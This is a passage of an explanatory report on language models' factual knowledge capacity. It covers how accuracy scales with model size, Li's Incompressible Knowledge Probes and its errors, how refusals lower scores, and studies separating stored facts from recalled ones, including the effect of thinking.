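- **Later facts can erase earlier ones.** A model that had learned 76% of a set of book authors knew none of them after training on company longitudes. Ordinary pretraining mixes its data, so forgetting should be milder there, but a rare fact that appears only early on could still get lost.
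- **Models store some facts twice.** Learning who represents a company, and also which company that person represents, took as much room as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same was true of two companies' longitudes and the difference between them. Closely related fields about one company, such as its type and its type code, did share space.
- **Skills compete with facts.** Models learned fewer facts when they also trained on judging product reviews or on recognising whether one sentence follows from another.

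The duplication may partly reflect training settings. Basareh and colleagues later found that well-tuned small transformers could save space on related facts.

Later work also moved from small models trained on evenly repeated facts to released models trained on ordinary text. On questions about facts of widely varying popularity, the accuracy of released models rises with the logarithm of their size. Li, for example, found a gain of about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters across 93 open models. This logarithmic trend is consistent with capacity that grows linearly with size.

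### Why accuracy grows with the logarithm of size

Four assumptions are enough to derive the pattern.

1. Fact frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common fact appears in proportion to 1/k. The thousandth most common fact then appears a thousandth as often as the most common one.
2. A model learns facts in order of frequency. It knows every fact down to some rank K and none below it.
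3. K is proportional to the number of parameters N, so K = cN for some constant c.
4. The test covers facts from rank a to rank b, with equally many questions in every tenfold band. Ranks 1 million to 10 million get as many questions as ranks 10 million to 100 million.

The model answers the questions between a and K, so its accuracy is the share of the logarithmic range that lies above its cutoff:

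accuracy = log(K/a) / log(b/a) = [log N + log(c/a)] / log(b/a)

Only log N changes from one model to the next, so each tenfold increase in size adds 1/log₁₀(b/a) to accuracy, until the model has learned every fact on the test.

Suppose a model stores one fact for every 100 parameters, and the test covers facts from rank 100,000 to rank 100 billion. That range spans six factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in parameters should raise the score by a sixth of the total, or about 17 percentage points.

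| Parameters | Facts the model knows | Accuracy on this test | Accuracy if all 100 billion facts had an equal chance of coming up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 million | 33% | 0.01% |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 67% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 83% | 10% |

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 90 million facts, and going from 100 billion to 1 trillion adds 9 billion, but each step raises the score by the same 17 points. The last column shows the same models' scores on a test that draws equally from all the facts, where the score goes up tenfold at each step. The models store the same number of facts per parameter at every size, so the apparent slowdown comes from how the first test samples facts.

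Zipf's law makes the fourth assumption natural. If people ask about a fact as often as it appears in text, the chance of a question about rank k is proportional to 1/k, so every tenfold band of ranks gets an equal share of the questions. A test with equal numbers of questions from each tenfold band of popularity has the same spread.

Real frequencies may fall faster with rank. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimates from 65,026 topics in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, that frequency is inversely proportional to rank to the power 1.23. Questions asked in proportion to frequency would then concentrate on common facts, and the four models in the table would score 68%, 83%, 92% and 97%, with each gain about 59% of the one before. A test with equal numbers of questions from each popularity band would still give a straight line.

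The other assumptions can be loosened a little too. If K grew only with the square root of size, the line would stay straight, but each tenfold increase in size would add 8 percentage points instead of 17. Real models also don't have a sharp cutoff. They miss some common facts and store some rare ones, which flattens the line near 0% and 100%.

Under Zipf's law, if a model's frequency cutoff falls to a tenth, ten times as many facts lie above it. Li also explains the logarithm through Zipf's law, but says it arises because the number of facts above the cutoff grows only logarithmically, which is much too slow. The logarithm has to come from the choice of questions.

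The results of Li's test follow a straight line partly because of the test's design. It has seven tiers of 200 questions, with boundaries set by six reference models ranging from half a billion parameters to a frontier model. A question goes into a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. Each step up in size therefore lets a model answer roughly 200 more questions, which pushes the results towards a straight line. The fit is still informative because most of the 93 models were not used to sort the questions.

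### Size and popularity together

Smith and colleagues put size and popularity into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used software to check whether the references were real and accurate. (One of the researchers co-founded the company behind the software. The others checked its verdicts against human judgements and found that it never passed an invented reference.) For 16 dense models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

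score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Size and popularity together explain 60% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest comes from differences in training, since models of the same size could score up to 0.23 apart.

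V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. According to the formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to reach 0.90 on the dropout topic through size alone.

The references support the assumption that models learn common facts first. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. These medians don't show how far down the ranking each model's knowledge goes, because the models chose which papers to name. The number of works on a topic is also only a stand-in for how often the topic came up in training, since Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data.

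### A claimed upper bound

Jiang and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, avoided that problem by using models with public training data. They tested 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters on 12,671 facts, such as birthplaces and company headquarters. They worded each question 20 ways, and the models answered each wording 20 times. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected name.

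Their predictor starts from counts. For each fact, they found the share of training documents that mention the subject, P(s), the share that mention the answer, P(o), and the share that mention both, P(s,o). They then calculated

I = P(s,o) × log₂ [ P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o)) ]

The fraction compares how often the two names appear together with how often they would by chance. I is therefore high when they appear together often and apart seldom. Taking the logarithm of I and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives a score called MI. The last step brings in the number of parameters, Φ:

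SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

Because MI is below 1, a larger model gets a slightly higher SMI for the same fact.

Two of their examples show why joint appearances alone are a poor guide to accuracy. Csepel SC, a sports club, appears in 398 passages, and 172 of them also mention Budapest, where it is based. Accuracy on that fact was 66%. Ohio and Columbus appear together in 1.2 million passages, yet accuracy on the state's capital was only 19%. Ohio appears in almost 12 million passages, and most of them don't mention Columbus.

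For every model above 1 billion parameters, SMI explained more of the variation in accuracy than the count of joint appearances did, with SMI explaining 72% to 87%. Its advantage was largest on the rarest fifth of the facts. For Pythia-12B, SMI explained 76% of the variation on those facts and the count explained 5%.

Those percentages are averages over groups of facts with similar scores. For a single fact, the prediction is typically off by about 27 percentage points. Model size has almost no effect in the formula. A fact with an MI of 0.5 gets an SMI of 0.489 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.491 for one with 176 billion. Each model also has its own fitted line. The method is good at ranking facts by how likely a given model is to know them, but it is little help in predicting what a larger model would add.

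Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that what a model can retain from pretraining alone has an intrinsic upper bound. Even at the highest possible SMI, their fitted lines reach an accuracy of only 53% for BLOOM (176 billion parameters) and 63% for their own 13-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over all the facts rises with the logarithm of model size and is still below 20% for BLOOM.

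The data support diminishing returns per parameter but not a bound. Facts with an SMI of 1 are the highest-scoring in the collection, but their exposure is still finite. The scoring also keeps accuracy down. For "Paris is located in", the expected answer was "Europe", and accuracy was 4%, probably because "France" is the more natural continuation. On birthplaces, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 19% to 28% depending on the question's wording. A model can therefore store a fact and still score poorly on awkward phrasings.

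The derivation above also predicts a straight line against the logarithm of size for models that store facts in proportion to their size. Jiang and colleagues report slower growth among the largest models, but this depends heavily on BLOOM, whose training data cover 46 human languages. Their own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on English web pages and Wikipedia, got 2,767 facts right at least 40% of the time, while BLOOM, which is 25 times larger, got 2,076. The difference in training data is a more likely explanation than a limit on what weights can retain.

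They leave open whether their findings hold for frontier-scale models. V4 Pro has nine times as many parameters as BLOOM and scored 0.85 overall in Smith and colleagues' test, above the 0.76 to 0.81 of the leading closed models. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the largest open models may not have reached a ceiling.

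## Whether newer models store more facts per parameter

A fixed storage limit would matter less if developers kept finding ways to fit more facts into the same number of weights. They have done something similar with skills. According to the Densing Law, a trend researchers reported in 2025, the model size needed for a given benchmark score halves about every three and a half months. Li built a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes partly to find out whether facts follow the same trend. Storage of facts has improved much more slowly, if at all, with recent open models scoring only slightly better on the test than open models of the same size from 2023.

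Li published the test in April 2026 and revised it heavily in July, after two outside researchers found errors in it. The figures below come from the July version unless noted.

### Fourteen hundred questions

Li sorted the test's 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six landmark models of increasing size. Tier 7 holds the questions that no landmark model could answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, and such questions are usually ambiguous.

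| Tier | Landmark | Parameters | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine founded? |
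| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill located? |

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of the questions it proposed fell into the two easiest tiers, no matter how hard Li asked it to make them, because a model cannot write questions about facts it hasn't stored. For the harder tiers, Li took 557 questions from Wikidata and wrote 345 about computer scientists whose citation counts range from ten to tens of thousands. The questions about computer scientists ask for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Full marks require both parts, because otherwise a model with no information about the person could score by naming a popular field.

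Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. In the July version, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, and a model's result is the average of its seven tier scores. Li also removed 89 faulty questions, leaving 1,311.

Because wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing can inflate the scores of the weakest models. SmolLM2, which has only 360 million parameters, scored 18% on tier 7, while GPT-5.5 scored 20%. SmolLM2 answered every question and got 82% wrong, so it was presumably guessing. Some of these questions, such as which country a mountain is in, are easy to guess because they have few plausible answers.

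### From scores to sizes

Li ran the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The line gives 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Its R² is 0.910, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)*, the public toolkit for running the test, listed the same calibration in the summer of 2026.

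Inverting the equation gives an estimate of a model's size from its score. To test this, Li removed one model at a time, refitted the line to the others and used it to predict the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. An error of one percentage point in the score changes the size estimate by about 16%, so small differences in how models respond can change it considerably.

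The test also bears on whether idle experts store facts. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. The outside researchers pointed out, about the April version, that part of this difference arises because active counts fall mostly between 10 and 40 billion, a range too narrow to explain much of the variation. When they compared prediction errors instead, total parameters had a smaller advantage, with a median error of 1.49 against 1.69 for active parameters. The controlled experiment in *Physics of Language Models* is still stronger evidence that idle experts store facts.

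Laboratory results and data on released models conflict on whether mixture-of-experts models store more than dense ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's mixture-of-experts models stored 1.3 times less per total parameter than dense models, but in Li's data, released mixture-of-experts models score 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of the same total size. The laboratory result applies to models filled to capacity, and released models may never be full. Mixture-of-experts models also tend to be newer, and developers can train them on more text because each token takes less compute. These differences could explain the conflict, but nobody has tested whether they do.

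### Same size, later date

If the Densing Law applied to facts, a model released three and a half months after another of the same size would score as if it had twice the parameters. On Li's test, doubling the parameters adds about 4.5 points, so scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.29 points a month.

To measure the real gain, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

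score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

where "months" is the release date counted from the start of 2024. The coefficient β₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. It came out at +0.0013, or 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33 points. The Densing pace is far outside that interval.

| What the regression uses | Gain per month, in points |
|---|---|
| Size and release date | +0.13 |
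| The same, with a term for thinking mode | +0.08 |
| The same, with terms for thinking mode and mixture of experts | +0.07 |
| Size and release date, without models under 1 billion parameters | +0.20 |
| Active parameters and release date | +0.84 |
| Release date alone | +0.95 |
| Densing pace, for comparison | +1.29 |

Newer models know more only because they are larger, so release date seems to matter a lot when size is left out of the comparison. Counting only active parameters also makes recent models seem to store more facts per parameter. More of them are mixtures of experts, and the count leaves out idle weights that also store facts.

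Li correctly calls the gain statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the interval is wide in terms of model size, because a few points correspond to a large difference in parameters. At the central estimate of 0.13 points a month, a new model matches one released a year earlier that has 1.3 times as many parameters. At the top of the interval the factor is 1.9, and at the bottom there is a slight loss. Over the 32 months in the sample, the central estimate adds up to about a doubling. The Densing pace, by comparison, is elevenfold a year.

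Excluding the smallest models, which are the most likely to score points by guessing, raises the estimate to 0.20 points a month, with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The data therefore rule out rapid compression of facts but are consistent with slow improvement, which could come from better-filtered text or longer training.

Li ran the same regression on scores that developers had published for four other benchmarks. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science problems.

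| Test | Open models | Variation that size explains | Gain per month at a fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | 93 | 91% | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 |

(The first row differs slightly from the main result because it uses a different sample.) On GPQA Diamond, open models of a given size gained about 24 points a year. Scores at a fixed size have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning, and size alone predicts those scores less well. SimpleQA fits this pattern, but ten models are weak evidence of a trend, and developers choose which scores to publish. The contrast between Li's test and GPQA Diamond is based on far more data.

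### Ten trillion parameters or one and a half

The April version attracted attention for its estimates of the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. OpenAI has not published the model's size.

The two outside researchers reran Li's code and found two serious problems, the first in the scoring. At that time a wrong answer lost a full point, so a small model that guessed on the hard tiers could score below zero on them. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero, which raised the scores of small models and made the line flatter. GPT-5.5 scored higher than any of the open models, so its estimate came from extending the line beyond them, and a flatter line reaches a given score at a larger model size.

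The other problem was faulty questions. The researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, mostly questions about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. One asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys have changed the answer. Li had already checked the Wikidata questions for the hard tiers and found that some were in tier 7 only because the official answer was wrong. Models had been answering these correctly, so the questions moved down to tier 5 once Li corrected the answers.

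With both problems fixed, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to about 28 points instead of 15, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers took the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to its settings to estimate the size of closed models, and they did not present the new figure as the true size. Estimates for models of known size are also sensitive to these settings. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and its estimate fell from 3.1 trillion to 680 billion.

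In a public reply, Li accepted the criticism and said that coding agents had produced the paper, code and website in about four days, with no outside review. Li also listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size for ten combinations of scoring rule and calibration set. The estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that it would not be honest to give a single number and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

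The July version drops the penalty, so there are no longer negative scores to handle. GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6%, which the fitted line converts to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.5 to 15 trillion. That range does not account for the choice of scoring rule. Tables in the same version show that other penalties would give estimates from 1 to 4.9 trillion. Fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models would raise the 4.7 trillion estimate to 5.5 trillion.

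Even with better scoring, a model's score depends on both how many parameters it has and how many facts it stores in each. The size of an open model is known, so its score gives some indication of how densely it stores facts. For a closed model both are unknown, and Li's estimate assumes that it stores facts about as densely as the average open model. GPT-5.5 is smaller than the estimate if OpenAI trains more thoroughly on obscure text, and larger if GPT-5.5 refuses more questions than open models do. Li therefore describes the results as effective knowledge capacity, expressed as the size of a typical open model with the same score.

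The time trend held up much better than the size estimates. The outside researchers refitted the April data with separate terms for each of 22 developers, and then for each of 33 model families. They also tried leaving out the landmark models and the variants with thinking mode, and they scored the tiers both ways. The monthly gain stayed within 0.4 points of zero every time, whereas the Densing pace implied a gain of 1.17 points in that version. The April paper's own estimate was slightly negative, at −0.10 points. The trend is more robust because it compares models of known size, which requires no extrapolation.

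### Known but not said

Newer models could be storing more facts per parameter even if the trend in scores is flat. Developers train chat models to admit ignorance instead of guessing, and Li's scoring gives a model no credit for a question it declines, even when the answer is in its weights.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Li's equation would put their sizes at about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic has published neither size, and the newer model could be smaller, but a 22-fold cut is hard to believe. The older model got 77% of the tier 5 questions right and only 8% wrong, so it knew most of what it was asked, although Li describes it as bluffing where the newer one refuses.

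Open models show the effect at a known size. Meta released three versions of Llama with about 70 billion parameters:

| Model | Score | Tier 4 questions declined | Size that the score implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 57.0% | 13% | 116 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.2% | 34% | 58 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8% | 15% | 113 billion |

The difference between the last two versions arose mostly because Llama 3.1 answered fewer questions, not because the amount stored in the weights doubled. The extreme case is Hermes 3, an open model with 405 billion parameters, which declined more than 90% of the tier 5 questions and got the score that the fitted line predicts for a model with 22 billion parameters.

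Penalizing wrong answers raises the size estimates for cautious models relative to less cautious ones. With no penalty, Li estimates 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1, which almost never declines a question, and 538 billion for the more cautious Claude Opus 4.7. With a full penalty, both estimates are 1.2 trillion. This doesn't solve the problem, because a fact that a model knows but declines to give scores zero with or without the penalty. Measuring such facts would require prompts that draw out the withheld answers, and Li lists finding such prompts as an open problem.

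Refusals probably don't explain the whole result. To hide a gain at the Densing pace, they would have to lower the newest models' scores by nearly 40 points more than they lowered the scores of models from 2023. That is much more than the gaps between the Llama versions, and it would have to be the average across models, including the many that rarely refuse. But refusals could easily hide a gain of two or three points a year. Neither Li nor the outside researchers included refusal rates in their regressions.

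### Whether there is room for more

Even if stored facts per parameter have stayed level, the reason could be either that models were close to a limit all along or that developers were putting their effort elsewhere.

If newer models store no more facts per parameter than older ones, a change in training data may be the reason. Developers have been training more on code, mathematics and synthetic data (text that other models wrote), because those improve the skills that customers pay for. This material contains few obscure facts, such as the year a town in Maine was founded. Lu and colleagues found that it also competes with facts for the same weights. A newer model could therefore use its weights better than an older one and still know no more obscure facts, because the extra room went to programming. Li's data cannot distinguish this from a true limit, since developers seldom publish their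 training mix.

Differences between models of similar size are more direct evidence against a limit. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and scored 74.8%, which the line predicts for a model with about 1.5 trillion. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Flash has 309 billion and scored 64.6%, close to what the line predicts for its size. Refusals don't explain the difference, because both models declined only 7 or 8% of the tier 5 questions. V4 Flash got 78% of that tier right and MiMo got 56%. GLM 4.7 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, which each have about 30 billion parameters and attempt nearly every tier 4 question, scored 54.0% and 47.0%.

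If MiMo already stored as many facts as a model of its size can, V4 Flash could not store so many more. Part of the gap may come from differences in which facts were in each model's training data, and a test of 1,311 questions samples only a tiny part of what a model stores. But the gap is equivalent to a fourfold difference in size.

Laboratory results also support this, since the models in *Physics of Language Models* reached full storage capacity only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. A founding year from Li's upper tiers probably appears far less often than that in ordinary training data, so the weights have room for many such facts that the model never learned. Developers could use that room by repeating or labelling the passages that contain these facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their invented biographies, if they thought obscure founding years were worth the computation.

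## Stored facts and facts a model can recall

Questions like those in Li's test don't show why a model gets an answer wrong. Its weights may lack the fact, or they may store it but the model fails to recall it. Correcting the error takes extra storage only if the fact is missing.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a Google Research study, distinguishes these cases by changing the prompt. A fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a passage like the one it trained on. It counts as known if the model can answer questions about it in more than one wording and in both directions.

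### One fact, five outcomes

Each fact in the study links a subject in a source text to an object that comes after it. For example, the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"). A reverse question asks for the subject, here which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The model answers each question eight times, and a second language model grades the answers. The grade is the share of right answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

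g(q) = right / (right + wrong)

The model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. The two definitions are then:

- **Encoded:** the model passes at least one of two passage tests. In one, it reads the Wikipedia passage up to the word "Boardwalk" and has to continue it. In the other, it reads the same passage with a direct question in place of the unfinished sentence.
- **Known:** the model passes all four ordinary questions, which are the direct question, the reverse question and a more conversational version of each.

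Thinking is text in which a model reasons before it answers. Calderon and colleagues switch it off for the passage tests, because a model might otherwise work the answer out instead of remembering it. They ask the four ordinary questions with thinking off and again with it on. The Oasis fact can then end up in any of five profiles:

1. Encoding failure: the model can neither complete the passage nor pass the four questions, even with thinking.
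2. Recall failure: it completes the passage but misses at least one of the four questions, even with thinking.
3. Direct recall: it completes the passage and passes all four questions without thinking.
4. Recall with thinking: it completes the passage but needs thinking to pass all four. It might first write down what it remembers of the band's early days in Manchester, and the name of the club then comes up.
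5. Inference without encoding: it cannot complete the passage but passes all four questions with thinking. It might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there in the 1990s. That is closer to a good guess than to a memory.

### What thirteen models had stored

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model picked them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote ten questions for each: the two passage tests, the four ordinary questions and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. Calderon and colleagues asked each of 13 models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million answers.

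| Profile (% of facts) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts in the benchmark. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the benchmark's facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking recovered more than half of these facts for both models, and 40 to 65% across all the models trained to think. It recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

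The definitions make the recall gap look larger than it would on a simple quiz, since a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one test, but as knowing it only if it passes four. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Counting only the direct questions would cut its recall failures from 35% of encoded facts to 17%, which is still about four times its rate of encoding failures.

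Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger adds to what it encodes without necessarily improving recall, but within Google's Gemma 3 family, size helped with both. The 27-billion-parameter model encoded far more facts than the 1-billion-parameter model, and the share of encoded facts it could recall without thinking was 47%, compared with 6%. Facts that the model encoded but could not recall without thinking also rose, from about 14% of the benchmark to 40%, but this was out of a much larger number of encoded facts.

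These results weaken the third premise of the argument for a ceiling, that gains depend on storing more. A model from early 2026 could have answered up to a third more of these questions correctly without storing any new facts.

### Why a stored fact fails to come up

Models recall facts worst when the question is least like the training text. Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones without thinking.

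Reverse questions are also harder, an effect researchers call the reversal curse. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In multiple-choice form, though, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models store the link in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer.

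Some reversal failures, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but can't recall it in the other, may be gaps in storage rather than in recall. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks, so the weights a model uses to recognise an answer may not be the ones it would need to generate it.

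A model can learn a fact and still be unable to recall it when the prompt is worded differently. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows this in an experiment with two copies of a small model, trained on invented countries and capitals. In the first stage of training, one copy saw its facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned new facts from identical statements. Both then gave the new capitals almost perfectly when the prompt repeated the opening of the statement. When the prompt was a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), the copy that had seen only statements in the first stage got 0% right, and the other got 97.7%.

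Training four times as long on the new facts did not help the copy that failed, but practice with other forms of request did, even when the practice answers were wrong. A model that had practised on mismatched capitals later got 64% of the list entries right.

This may explain why rewording the questions made no measurable difference to the 13 models in the WikiProfile study. Commercial models have been trained extensively on questions in many forms, unlike the small models that Jang and colleagues trained.

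Later training can also make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a specialised field cut its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65% to 44%. Its scores on multiple-choice tests held steady, so it could still recognise answers it no longer produced.

Many failures happen at the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on English questions. The share was 40 to 50% in 13 of the models, which ranged from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

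Two findings suggest that the weights already held many of the answers behind these corrections. Random first tokens and plausible but wrong ones lowered accuracy, and the models could solve most of the corrected questions by thinking, without a hint. Some of the corrections may still be lucky completions, because a first token reveals part of the answer.

### How thinking brings facts back

Thinking helps with a mathematical proof because there are steps to work through, but it is less obvious why it should help a model recall the year of an award. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Thinking can be switched on and off in all three without changing the weights. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds questions from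 templates.

Thinking might only make an answer that was already likely a little more likely. To find out whether it also reaches answers that the model would otherwise almost never give, Gekhman and colleagues drew 100 answers per question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

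where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question with 2 right answers out of 100 has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 19% and a pass@50 of 75%.

Thinking scored higher than not thinking up to 100 samples, often by a growing margin, and in some cases nearly doubled pass@k. This suggests it did more than reorder likely answers, since reordering alone would leave the two modes with about the same score at large k. Thinking helped no more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on simple ones, although only about a tenth of the SimpleQA questions needed several steps.

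One reason is that extra tokens let the model do more computation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately does only a fixed amount of work before its first word. Every token it writes beforehand adds another pass. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original.

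This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the right year, with either real thinking or the long filler. On SimpleQA the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank, and filler never quite matched real thinking.

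The other reason is that related facts act as cues. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any that gave away the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the same model with thinking switched off, and it did much better than with filler of the same length. For example, without thinking, the model could not correctly name the tenth king of Nepal. Given a list of the other kings, still without thinking, it could.

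The model recalls these cues from its own weights, so they can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in every sampled piece of thinking. On SimpleQA, 41% of the answers were right when all the intermediate facts were true, and 26% when at least one was invented. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71% and 32%.

Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both invented facts and wrong answers. To account for this, they compared thinking with and without invented facts on the same question. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean invented facts did no harm. So invented facts seem to make wrong answers more likely, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

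Checking the cues could therefore improve answers. In a simulation that kept only thinking with true facts, accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 27.9% to 31.3%. Without such a check, thinking can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) calls thinking-induced hallucination.

Developers can also train models to recall better without thinking. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, and tested the models on facts that were not in the training questions. The training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions from 30% to 46%. One or two tries were now often as good as 16 or 32 had been before, so the models were mostly giving answers they could already have found with more tries. The training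 did not help on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely found the right answer.

### Thinking on the most obscure questions

The gains from thinking are much smaller on Li's test of obscure facts. Across 30 models that Li ran with and without thinking, the average gain was 2.3 points, and 12 gained nothing or did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points. Li suspects that such losses arise largely because thinking made the models more cautious and so more likely to decline to answer.

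The averages also don't show that thinking helped most on the medium-hard questions, tiers 3 and 4, and not at all on tier 7. There is little to gain on the easiest questions either, because nearly every model already gets them right. A gain of 8 points on each of two tiers and none on the others would average 2.3 points over all seven. Li also asks only one question per fact, whereas WikiProfile requires right answers in both directions, and reverse questions are among those where thinking helps most.

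Thinking helps models recall some quite obscure facts. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gained the most, 17 points, and its tier 6 score rose from 16.5% without thinking to 46.4% with it. The weights were the same in both runs, so they must already have contained most of the additional answers.

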